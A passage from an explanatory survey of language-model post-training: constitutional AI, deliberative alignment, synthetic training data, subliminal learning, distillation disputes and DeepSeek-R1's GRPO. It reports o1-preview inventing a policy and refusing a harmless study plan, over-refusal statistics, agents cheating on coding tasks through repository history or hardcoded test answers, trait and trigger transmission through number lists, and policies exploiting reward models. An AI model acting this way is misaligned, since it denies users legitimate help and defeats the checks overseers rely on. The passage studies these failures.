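The second phase works like RLHF, except that a model compares the responses instead of people. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a base model, then takes as input the conversation, a principle, and the two responses labelled A and B, and predicts which letter comes next. The researchers wrote 16 more principles for this step. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

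Suppose that the shoplifting question comes up again. Response A declines and mentions food banks, and response B declines and lectures the user at length. The feedback model gives the letter A a probability of 60% and B 15%, with the remainder on other tokens. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 80% and 20%, and the 80% serves as the label for the pair. The reward model then learns from a softened version of the loss that InstructGPT used:

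$$\text{loss} = -\,p \log \sigma(g) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-g)$$

Here $p$ is the label and $g$ is the gap between the two scores. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(g) = p$, which means a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or about 1.39 for a label of 80%. When a human makes an either-or choice, $p$ is 1, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows. A soft label also shows how close the decision was. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones.

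In another version, the helpful model used chain of thought, reasoning step by step before it chose. After reasoning toward A, the model would give A a probability close to 100%, so the researchers limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. This kept the target gap between the two responses' scores to about 0.41 at most. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

### The labels that stayed human

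Bai and colleagues trained their constitutional models with human labels for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied a little over 40% of its data. The model that wrote the critiques had also learned to be helpful from human comparisons. People wrote the principles, the worked examples that showed the models how to apply them, and nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts. Crowdworkers also judged the finished models.

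In those judgements, the constitutional models were less harmful than models trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. After the first phase, SFT on the revisions, the model was still more harmful than the one trained on human harmlessness labels. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Adding chain of thought made the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

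The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, which taught the older model to give them. When asked for the best career path for a woman, for example, it replied that it was unable to respond. For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explains its objection over an equally harmless but evasive one, so the older model lost points for evasiveness it had learned in training. Part of the gain therefore came from better instructions, which Anthropic could also have given to human labellers. But rewriting a principle takes minutes, much less time than collecting new human comparisons, and the researchers gave this saving as one of their reasons for the method.

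The policy could still over-optimise against the reward model. After too much training, it became harsh towards users or ended its answers to most red-team prompts with stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses.

### Deliberative alignment

A model trained with constitutional AI has to infer the principles from examples generated with them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this is an inefficient way to learn a rule, and that earlier models also had no time to think about borderline cases before responding. OpenAI's o-series models, beginning with o1, write out a chain of thought before they answer, and deliberative alignment trains them to use it to recall and apply safety policies.

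1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. A program takes a prompt from a known safety category, such as violence or extremism, and puts the policy for that category into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The model reasons about the policy and answers.
3. A judge model with access to the policy scores the results, and the program discards the poor ones.
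4. The program deletes the policy from the system prompt and fine-tunes the model on the user's prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, and the same judge contributes to the reward.

The model learns the rules because the fourth step deletes the policy. The reasoning still cites the policy, but the model can no longer copy from it, so it has to store the policy's content in its parameters to predict that reasoning token by token. Developers could instead leave the policies in the system prompt permanently, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that such long prompts are slow to process and that the model may miss the relevant instruction.

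In an example from OpenAI, a user writes to o1 in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The user asks how to take payments for a porn site that the police can't trace, and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the text and notes that running such a site may be legal. It then concludes that the user is asking for help with wrongdoing by trying to avoid the police, which the policy forbids, and refuses in one sentence.

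The essay *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up OpenAI's method as constitutional AI plus chain of thought. That describes the ingredients fairly, but Anthropic's 2022 method used the principles to shape the labels and not afterwards, whereas o1 can recall them while answering a user.

### What the judge sees

When the judge filters training examples, it receives the policy, the reasoning and the answer. During reinforcement learning it receives the policy and the answer but not the reasoning, according to *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact. Withholding the reasoning is meant to avoid teaching the model to hide bad intentions, since penalising the reasoning can change its text without changing the model's behaviour.

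This protects the reasoning only in the last stage. By then, SFT has trained the model to reproduce reasoning that a judge approved, so a chain of thought that cites the right rule is partly evidence that the model has learned to write such passages. BlueDot Impact notes that a chain of thought can be a rationalisation written after the fact, in which case the filter may select for good explanations without selecting for good decisions.

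### Refusals and over-refusals

OpenAI (2024) reported the following results in the o1 system card, the safety testing report it published with the model. An automated grader checked whether each model avoided unsafe output on harmful prompts and whether it answered harmless ones. GPT-4o is an earlier OpenAI model that does not reason before answering.

| Test | Desired behaviour | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
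| Standard harmful prompts | Safe output | 99% | 100% |
| Harder harmful prompts | Safe output | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat | Safe output | 94.5% | 98% |
| Standard harmless prompts | An answer | 91% | 93% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts that look dangerous | An answer | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful prompts with images | Safe output | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless prompts with images | An answer | 48% | 96% |

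With text alone, o1 did better on both sides of the trade-off that had troubled Meta. It was much safer on the harder prompts and refused slightly fewer of the harmless ones in XSTest, which contains questions that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. With images, o1 answered twice as many of the harmless prompts but also let through a few more of the harmful ones.

OpenAI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On StrongREJECT, an academic collection of jailbreaks, o1 was considerably more robust than GPT-4o against the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that these attacks were designed for models that do not reason about policies, so attacks aimed at the reasoning itself might work better.

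The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the table can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed. According to the paper's introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reproduces with a Chinese translation, experiments on the separate stages indicated that fine-tuning on the filtered reasoning gives the model a strong starting tendency, which reinforcement learning then refines.

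### Invented rules and surviving habits

A model that applies a written policy from memory can recall it incorrectly. OpenAI used a monitor to look for deception in about 102,000 responses from o1-preview, an earlier release of o1, to synthetic prompts. The monitor flagged 180. In 91 of these, the model had made up a policy and then withheld information because of it. Such cases are rare, at about one response in 1,100. In one, a user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that admissions essays are a kind of assessment and that institutions warn against using AI to cheat. It concluded that writing one would be "doping", and refused. A reader would not have expected this refusal from any version of the written policy.

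Pathmanathan and Huang found another weakness in small open models, which did not reliably use the safe behaviour they had learned. They had seven reasoning models write safety reasoning, trained six ordinary chat models on it, and sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts that produced an unsafe response the first time, more than half of the sampled responses were safe.

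The researchers also compared each trained student with the same model before training. The two models' token probabilities were closer on unsafe responses, which suggests that those responses came from behaviors the training had not replaced. Pathmanathan and Huang used this finding to build a filter that picks from eight responses the one whose internal representation is least like the original model's. The filter reduced the success rate of three sets of attacks by 28% to 35% on average, and it still helped after reinforcement learning. It also reduced the models' performance on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by 8% to 11%.

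This result complicates the reasoning behind the KL penalty, because staying close to a reference model is only as safe as the reference model itself, and a model trained purely for helpfulness is a poor reference for safety. The findings may not fully apply to OpenAI's models, because the students had at most 14 billion parameters and learned from other models' reasoning, while in OpenAI's method a reasoning model generates examples for its own further training.

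### Claude's constitution and the Model Spec in 2026

Anthropic has replaced its lists of short principles with a long essay, *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Mor, Abend and colleagues observe in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it runs to 84 pages and is written mainly for Claude. It puts more weight on explaining reasons than on fixed rules, but Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that it keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

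In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and says it aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. It admits that Claude's behaviour may fall short of that vision and promises to be open about this, for example in its system cards.

Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), describes how the company uses the constitution in training. Claude generates several kinds of synthetic data from it: material that helps a model learn and understand the document, conversations where it might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions. The rankings continue the AI comparisons of 2022. The material that helps a model learn the document is closer to what OpenAI did with o1, because it teaches the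 content directly. OpenAI's contrast between the two companies' methods was accurate in 2024, but it no longer describes Anthropic's training.

By contrast, OpenAI says it writes its Model Spec, first published in 2024, mainly for people, so that employees, users and policymakers can debate how models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The Spec gives each rule and instruction a level of authority. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, such as those on serious physical harm. They can override defaults such as tone, so a user who asks for a comedy roast should generally get one.

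OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. It trains towards the Spec with different techniques for different behaviours, and says deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution. A model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

OpenAI has also measured how closely its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 short conversations, reviewed by researchers, that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, the reasoning model o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Older models are at a disadvantage because the Spec changed after their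 training. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and was also the grader, which may be a coincidence. The prompts were everyday ones, so the results are weak evidence of how the models respond to adversarial prompts.

### The case for written principles

Bai and colleagues argue that every assistant follows some set of principles, and that developers can either state them or leave them implicit in the data. Tens of thousands of human comparisons are hard to interpret even when a company publishes them, because nobody can read and summarise them all. A reader can go through 16 principles in a few minutes and object to one of them. OpenAI similarly argues that publishing the Spec lets people tell whether a surprising behaviour is a mistake or a decision, and forces the company to make changes openly. In OpenAI's view, a model's intelligence can't replace a public text, because questions of value often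 have no answer that everyone accepts.

AI feedback also spares annotators the unpleasant work of comparing harmful responses, which a feedback model does instead. Bai and colleagues hoped that manual red teaming would become unnecessary too. They also warned that a developer who no longer needs human feedback could release a model that few people have observed.

### How a judge reads the document

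Publishing the principles doesn't show how a model applies them. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, the same feedback principles could produce a more or less extreme policy, depending on whether the researchers limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. A reader could not have predicted that difference from the constitution.

Guo and Wolfe gave their grader the whole Spec in its instructions, but it judged more accurately when each test also came with a rubric, a short note on what compliance meant in that case. In one test, a bot may only ever reply with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three. Under the rubric, anything other than one haiku fails. Without it, a grader might reasonably have given credit for helping the user.

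Human judges also read instructions differently, as InstructGPT's forty contractors did, but their mistakes are partly different and tend to average out over many comparisons. If a single judge model misreads a clause, it can repeat the error in every label that depends on that clause, and the policy will learn the error as a rule. Mowshowitz is particularly worried about this in deliberative alignment, where the judge and the policy may share faults. People check the results after training, but they can only catch errors that show in the outputs. Anthropic draws a different principle for each comparison, which made its reward model more robust and gives some protection against a badly worded principle, but this doesn't correct a bias that the judge brings to every comparison.

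The public text may also differ from the one used in training. OpenAI says the Spec does not contain every internal policy distinction, and o1 learned from internal policies. So an outsider who has read the Spec closely may still not know the exact rule behind a refusal.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with and without the rubrics would show which clauses the judge already interprets as their writers intended. Guo and Wolfe think this may be the more important use of the rubrics, but they left discussing it to future work.

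## Nemotron: training data written by other models

Anthropic's 2022 method used a model to judge which responses were harmless, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Within two years, models did most of the writing and judging in some pipelines. NVIDIA names most of the models that wrote the training data for its Nemotron language models, so its reports are useful for tracing this change.

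According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training was synthetic, meaning a model had written it. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half for the reward model and preference training. Meta had collected 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 the year before.

### From a topic to a training example

NVIDIA's team said it made the switch because good human data took a lot of time and money to collect, and the existing open datasets were no longer good enough for the best models. Its pipeline had three main steps.

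1. Prompt generation. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, listed broad topics and then subtopics. With some topics that people had collected, this made 3,000. The model wrote questions about each one and then rewrote them in more detail, because its first attempts were usually very short.
2. Response generation. A model wrote conversations of three turns, playing both the assistant and the user. For the user's part it received a description of a personality, and the team cut phrases such as "Thank you for" to make the user sound more like a real one.
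3. Scoring. A reward model scored each conversation, and the team discarded those below a threshold.

For preference training, several models answered the same prompt. If the prompt had a known answer, or a program could check the response, the team used a correct response as the preferred one and an incorrect response as the rejected one. For other prompts, the team at first had a language model compare two responses in both orders, and kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. On the hardest chat comparisons in RewardBench, a test for reward models, this kind of judge was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. NVIDIA's reward model was right 87% of the time, so the team switched to it.

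That reward model had learned from 10,000 examples in which people rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA found that separate ratings made it easier to tell a helpful answer from one that was merely long. Through the reward model, the human ratings and any mistakes in them affected far more data than the annotators had seen.

The team also used the reward model's scores to change DPO. DPO uses only the order of two responses, so it trains the model to make a rejected response less likely even if it was nearly as good as the preferred one. NVIDIA's variant, reward-aware preference optimisation, also uses the size of the gap between their scores. If the reward model scores one response 0.4 higher than the other, training aims for the same gap between the policy's scaled log ratios, which corresponds to a 60% preference. Mathematically, this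 is the soft label that Anthropic used in 2022. Three rounds of this training raised the model's score on a test of following precise instructions from 61.7% to 79.9%. Each round took the previous round's model as its reference, so the limit on drift moved with the model, as it had at Meta.

The first model that NVIDIA trained on data generated by Mixtral surpassed Mixtral itself, then generated better data for training the next model. NVIDIA attributes the improvement over Mixtral to a stronger base model. This explanation fits OpenAI's view in 2022 that post-training mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

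### The sources behind Nemotron 3 Ultra

By June 2026, the amount of data had grown far beyond InstructGPT's demonstrations, which came to roughly half a million tokens. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that uses 55 billion of them for each token. Its two SFT stages had room for about 70 billion tokens, including prompts and tool output, which is more than any group of contractors could have written.

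| Skill | Model that wrote the responses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V3.2 and its Speciale version | 3.7 million, plus proofs |
| Competitive programming | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.5 million |
| Work in a computer terminal | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 370,000 |
| Code for graphics processors | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | 100,000 |
| Chat | GLM-5 | – |
| Web search | MiniMax 2.1 and 2.5, GLM 5.1, GPT-OSS-120B | – |
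| Repairing software | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder-480B | – |

GPT-OSS-120B is from OpenAI, and the rest are from Chinese companies. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but licences still limited which data NVIDIA could use. One public collection had more than 97,000 search sessions written by GPT-OSS-120B, and NVIDIA kept only about 21,700 because the sources of the others were not cleared for commercial use.

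The chat data came from a form of rejection sampling. NVIDIA took opening prompts from public collections of conversations, had GLM-5 write several responses to each, and picked the best with a generative reward model, which reasons in text before it scores. GLM-5 also played the user in later turns, following strategies such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. In some conversations, the team left weaker responses in the earlier turns and trained Nemotron only on the last response, so that it would learn to recover from its own poor answers.

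People had written many of the original questions, and outside vendors helped find search problems that take 50 to 100 searches to solve. But for most of these skills, the model learned to imitate responses generated by other models.

### The safety examples

NVIDIA started with about 45,000 English safety examples from Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model in the family. The team matched each prompt to a response policy, a statement of how the model should handle that kind of request. A model then wrote a response under that policy, along with reasoning about the safety guidelines, much as OpenAI's o1 learned to do. In describing the safety data, NVIDIA names the translation model but not the model that wrote the English responses.

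The team then used a 4-billion-parameter translation model to translate these examples sentence by sentence into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. To filter out bad translations, they translated each one back into English and discarded it if its similarity to the original scored below 0.8, which removed 10% to 15% of the examples in each language. People looked at some of the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to check that the filter was catching real failures. The team drew about 15,000 of the remaining examples per language, which brought the total to about 135,000.

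Two thirds of the safety data is therefore machine translation of machine-written text. The back-translation filter can catch a sentence that has lost its meaning, but it is less able to catch a phrase translated too literally, which may return to English unchanged even though a native speaker would find it odd. It also can't detect an English answer that was poor to begin with or that doesn't suit the other country. If an answer recommends an American crisis line, for example, an accurate Japanese translation will too, and it will pass the filter.

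### Filtering the work of agents

An agent can complete a task in a way that nobody would want another model to copy. For the software repair data, NVIDIA ran a program over each trajectory, the full record of an agent's commands and their results. The program looked for these faults:

- The trajectory doesn't end with a valid submission.
- The agent used forbidden commands of git, the tool that stores a project's history, such as fetching outside changes or recovering old ones.
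- The agent went round in circles, editing and testing without getting closer, or undoing its own edits.
- It spent most of its turns reading and searching and rarely changed anything.
- Many of its tool calls were malformed.
- It left debugging code in the final version.
- It edited the code but never ran the tests.

The ban on git commands is probably meant to prevent cheating. These tasks come from real projects whose developers have since fixed the bug, and NVIDIA says elsewhere in the report that an agent could find the official fix in a repository's later history.

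Most of these rules concern how the agent worked, and a program can apply them to a very large number of trajectories with little compute. They are a weaker check on the quality of the result. An agent that wrote code to recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers could pass every check on the list.

### The case for synthetic data

Defenders of synthetic data argue, with good reason, that filtering and scoring can make it cleaner than human data. Human data is noisy. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed with each other, and Llama 2's answers were often as good as human-written ones. A company that pays for human demonstrations will be reluctant to throw away nine out of ten, but it can easily do that with a model's output. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's tool for generating such data, presents the filters as part of the design, since a record has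 to pass them before anyone trains on it.

The case for training on model-written data is strongest when an external check determines which outputs to keep. For GPU code, NVIDIA's team compiled each candidate program, checked its numerical results and measured its speed, then kept the fastest correct one. Few human programmers would produce examples that had passed so many tests. For chat, one model chooses which of another model's answers to keep, and its choices may be consistent without being right.

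Filtering also can't add material that the generator never produced. When NVIDIA compared its synthetic prompts with real users' prompts in 2024, the same model got higher helpfulness scores on the synthetic ones, which suggests that they were easier. The team mixed in real prompts partly for this reason.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering can miss what is wrong with a training example, because the problem doesn't always show in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues found this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment step by step. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards any output that contains more than correctly formatted numbers. A student model, which never sees the instruction, is trained to reproduce the numbers.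 When asked for its favourite animal, the student now says "cat" more often.

Nief and colleagues repeated this with several animals, using 10,000 number lists from each teacher model. Before training, an open Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with Qwen's standard opening instruction, and in 97.9% with one that identified the model as ChatGPT.

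Teacher and student have to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The vector makes the model talk about owls and, as a side effect, slightly changes which digits it picks. A student with the same parameters can match those digits by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. Another model represents owls differently, so learning to match the digits doesn't give it the same preference. When Blank and colleagues reset the student's activity along the learned vector to its old values, more than half of the new preference disappeared.

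The effect can transmit more than a harmless fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces, and trained three students on 100,000 of its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered to cheat. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on numbers, did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

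There are good reasons to doubt that this happens much in ordinary post-training. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's parameters and trains small add-on matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a typical LoRA trains about 0.4% as many numbers as full fine-tuning would. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-on matrices and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. In the setting that produced 50.4%, removing the standard opening instruction at test time cut the figure to 12.9%. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with LoRA. But Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

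Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then used its answers to unrelated questions as training data for other models. A student from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at letter counting. Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model from NVIDIA's family, scored 9.5% after the same kind of training, against 9.3% for a control.

Nemotron 3 Ultra probably inherited no hidden traits from DeepSeek, GLM or MiniMax, because it doesn't share a base model with any of them. The risk is higher when a company trains a model on the output of its own earlier models. NVIDIA did this in 2024, when a model built on an early checkpoint of Nemotron-4 wrote data for a later checkpoint. The same risk applies to Ultra's specialist teachers, many of which started from Ultra's own checkpoints. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through a judge's scores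 alone. Visible habits can spread without a shared base model. If GLM-5 tends to hedge, flatter or avoid a subject, a model trained on its output can learn to do the same by imitation, unless a filter removes those examples.

### The dispute over distillation

Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. NVIDIA used teachers that anyone can download. Distilling a closed model is more contentious because its owner controls access and usually forbids it.

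In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished responses and to grade responses against rubrics. The grading would let DeepSeek use Claude as a reward model in its own training. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

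Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, help from industry partners. Its statement describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check it. When TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out, none of the three companies had responded publicly.

In another accusation, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's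 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against Moonshot.

The Chinese government gave the fullest reply. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the American allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the US, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some independent researchers were also sceptical, pointing to the lack of evidence after US officials made such claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July.

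The two sides agree about the technique. Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms, and the loss of safeguards, since it thinks a model distilled this way is unlikely to keep Claude's refusals. That last point is plausible, because millions of answers about coding will include few refusals, and the coding answers alone are unlikely to transfer Claude's caution to a different base model.

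DeepSeek and MiniMax models wrote much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data. If Anthropic's accusations are correct, some of that data may derive indirectly from Claude. NVIDIA's list of sources would not show this, because it names only the models that wrote the data directly.

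## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

NVIDIA had the strongest reason to keep a training example when a program could test it, as with its GPU code. The same kind of test can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, without a model of human preferences. A program checks the policy's answer to a maths problem against the known answer, or runs its code against unit tests, and gives a reward if the result is correct.

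DeepSeek made this method famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. The method had got its name from a smaller project two months earlier.

### Tülu 3 and the name RLVR

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) called training on checkable answers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The paper came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and code along with its models. Other researchers had already trained models this way on mathematics alone, and *Tülu 3* made the method the last stage of a general recipe.

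They started from Llama 3.1 base models and fine-tuned them on about 939,000 prompts with responses. Next they ran DPO on about 354,000 preference pairs, and finally RLVR on 29,946 prompts. Half of these last prompts were maths problems with known answers. The other half contained instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The objective is InstructGPT's, without the pretraining term and with a checking function $v$ in place of the reward model:

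$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad v(x,y) = 10 \text{ if correct, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH test. The 70-billion-parameter model barely changed. The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the checker's output, but the results were noisier and worse than with the checker alone.

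Lambert and colleagues kept the KL penalty, and their results support that choice. When they weakened it by lowering β, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all their tests usually fell. The small model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1% after SFT to 87.2% after DPO and 85.5% after RLVR. Most of that loss came before RLVR, and at 405 billion parameters the RLVR stage slightly raised the safety score, so checkable rewards explain at most a small part of the decline.

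### R1-Zero: no demonstrations at all

DeepSeek first published its method in a January 2025 report, *DeepSeek-R1*. A fuller account appeared in *Nature* that September, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, was trained without SFT as an experiment. The team suspected that human examples of reasoning would hold the model back, partly because people tend to omit the steps where they check their work and change their minds.

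They took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it questions inside a short template. The template asked for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. Two rules, with equal weight, determined the reward:

- Accuracy. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a box, with the reference answer. For code, it ran the solution against test cases.
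- Format. The model had to put its reasoning inside the right tags.

The reward rules did not score the content of the reasoning. The team avoided learned reward models because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. That comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT used. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 late in training, compared with a limit of 1,000 for InstructGPT.

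On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as common, and "wait" went from nearly absent to frequent after about step 8,000. Nobody had shown the model how to recheck its work, but training reinforced rechecking because it led to more correct answers.

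It is hard to say how much of this was new. The base model had read a great deal of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. If the initial 15.6% had applied equally to every question, 16 rollouts would have included at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for reasoning. Imitation works better for weaker base models. DeepSeek ran similar reinforcement learning on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters and got 47.0% on AIME, but SFT on R1's output took a model of that size to 72.6%.

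R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, sometimes within one chain of thought. It was also poor at everyday requests. It scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to such requests. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same base model with conventional post-training, scored 70.0%.

### How GRPO turns right and wrong into an update

PPO's value function is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to guess from a half-finished response what reward will follow. That is especially hard with long reasoning, because the model may later contradict what it wrote at first. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024, removes the value function. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

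$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65, so training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rarer.

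If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question. With GRPO, the policy therefore learns only from questions it gets right some, but not all, of the time.

The advantages go into this objective, which training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_i\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

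$$D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_i$ a rollout and $D_i$ an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model. The clipping works as in PPO, but DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, whereas InstructGPT had used 0.2. This limited the ratio to between −9 and 11, and only the upper limit had any effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. The team found that tighter clipping removed the learning signal for many tokens and made the model worse.

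The KL penalty was also light, with a β of 0.001. For a response with a log ratio of 30, InstructGPT's penalty was 0.6 points of reward. DeepSeek-R1's penalty under the formula above is about 0.03, compared with an advantage of 1.73 for a correct answer in the example.

DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over R1-Zero's run. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability. Because the penalty measured the distance from a model at most 400 steps old, it slowed the policy's movement without limiting how far it could go from the base model.

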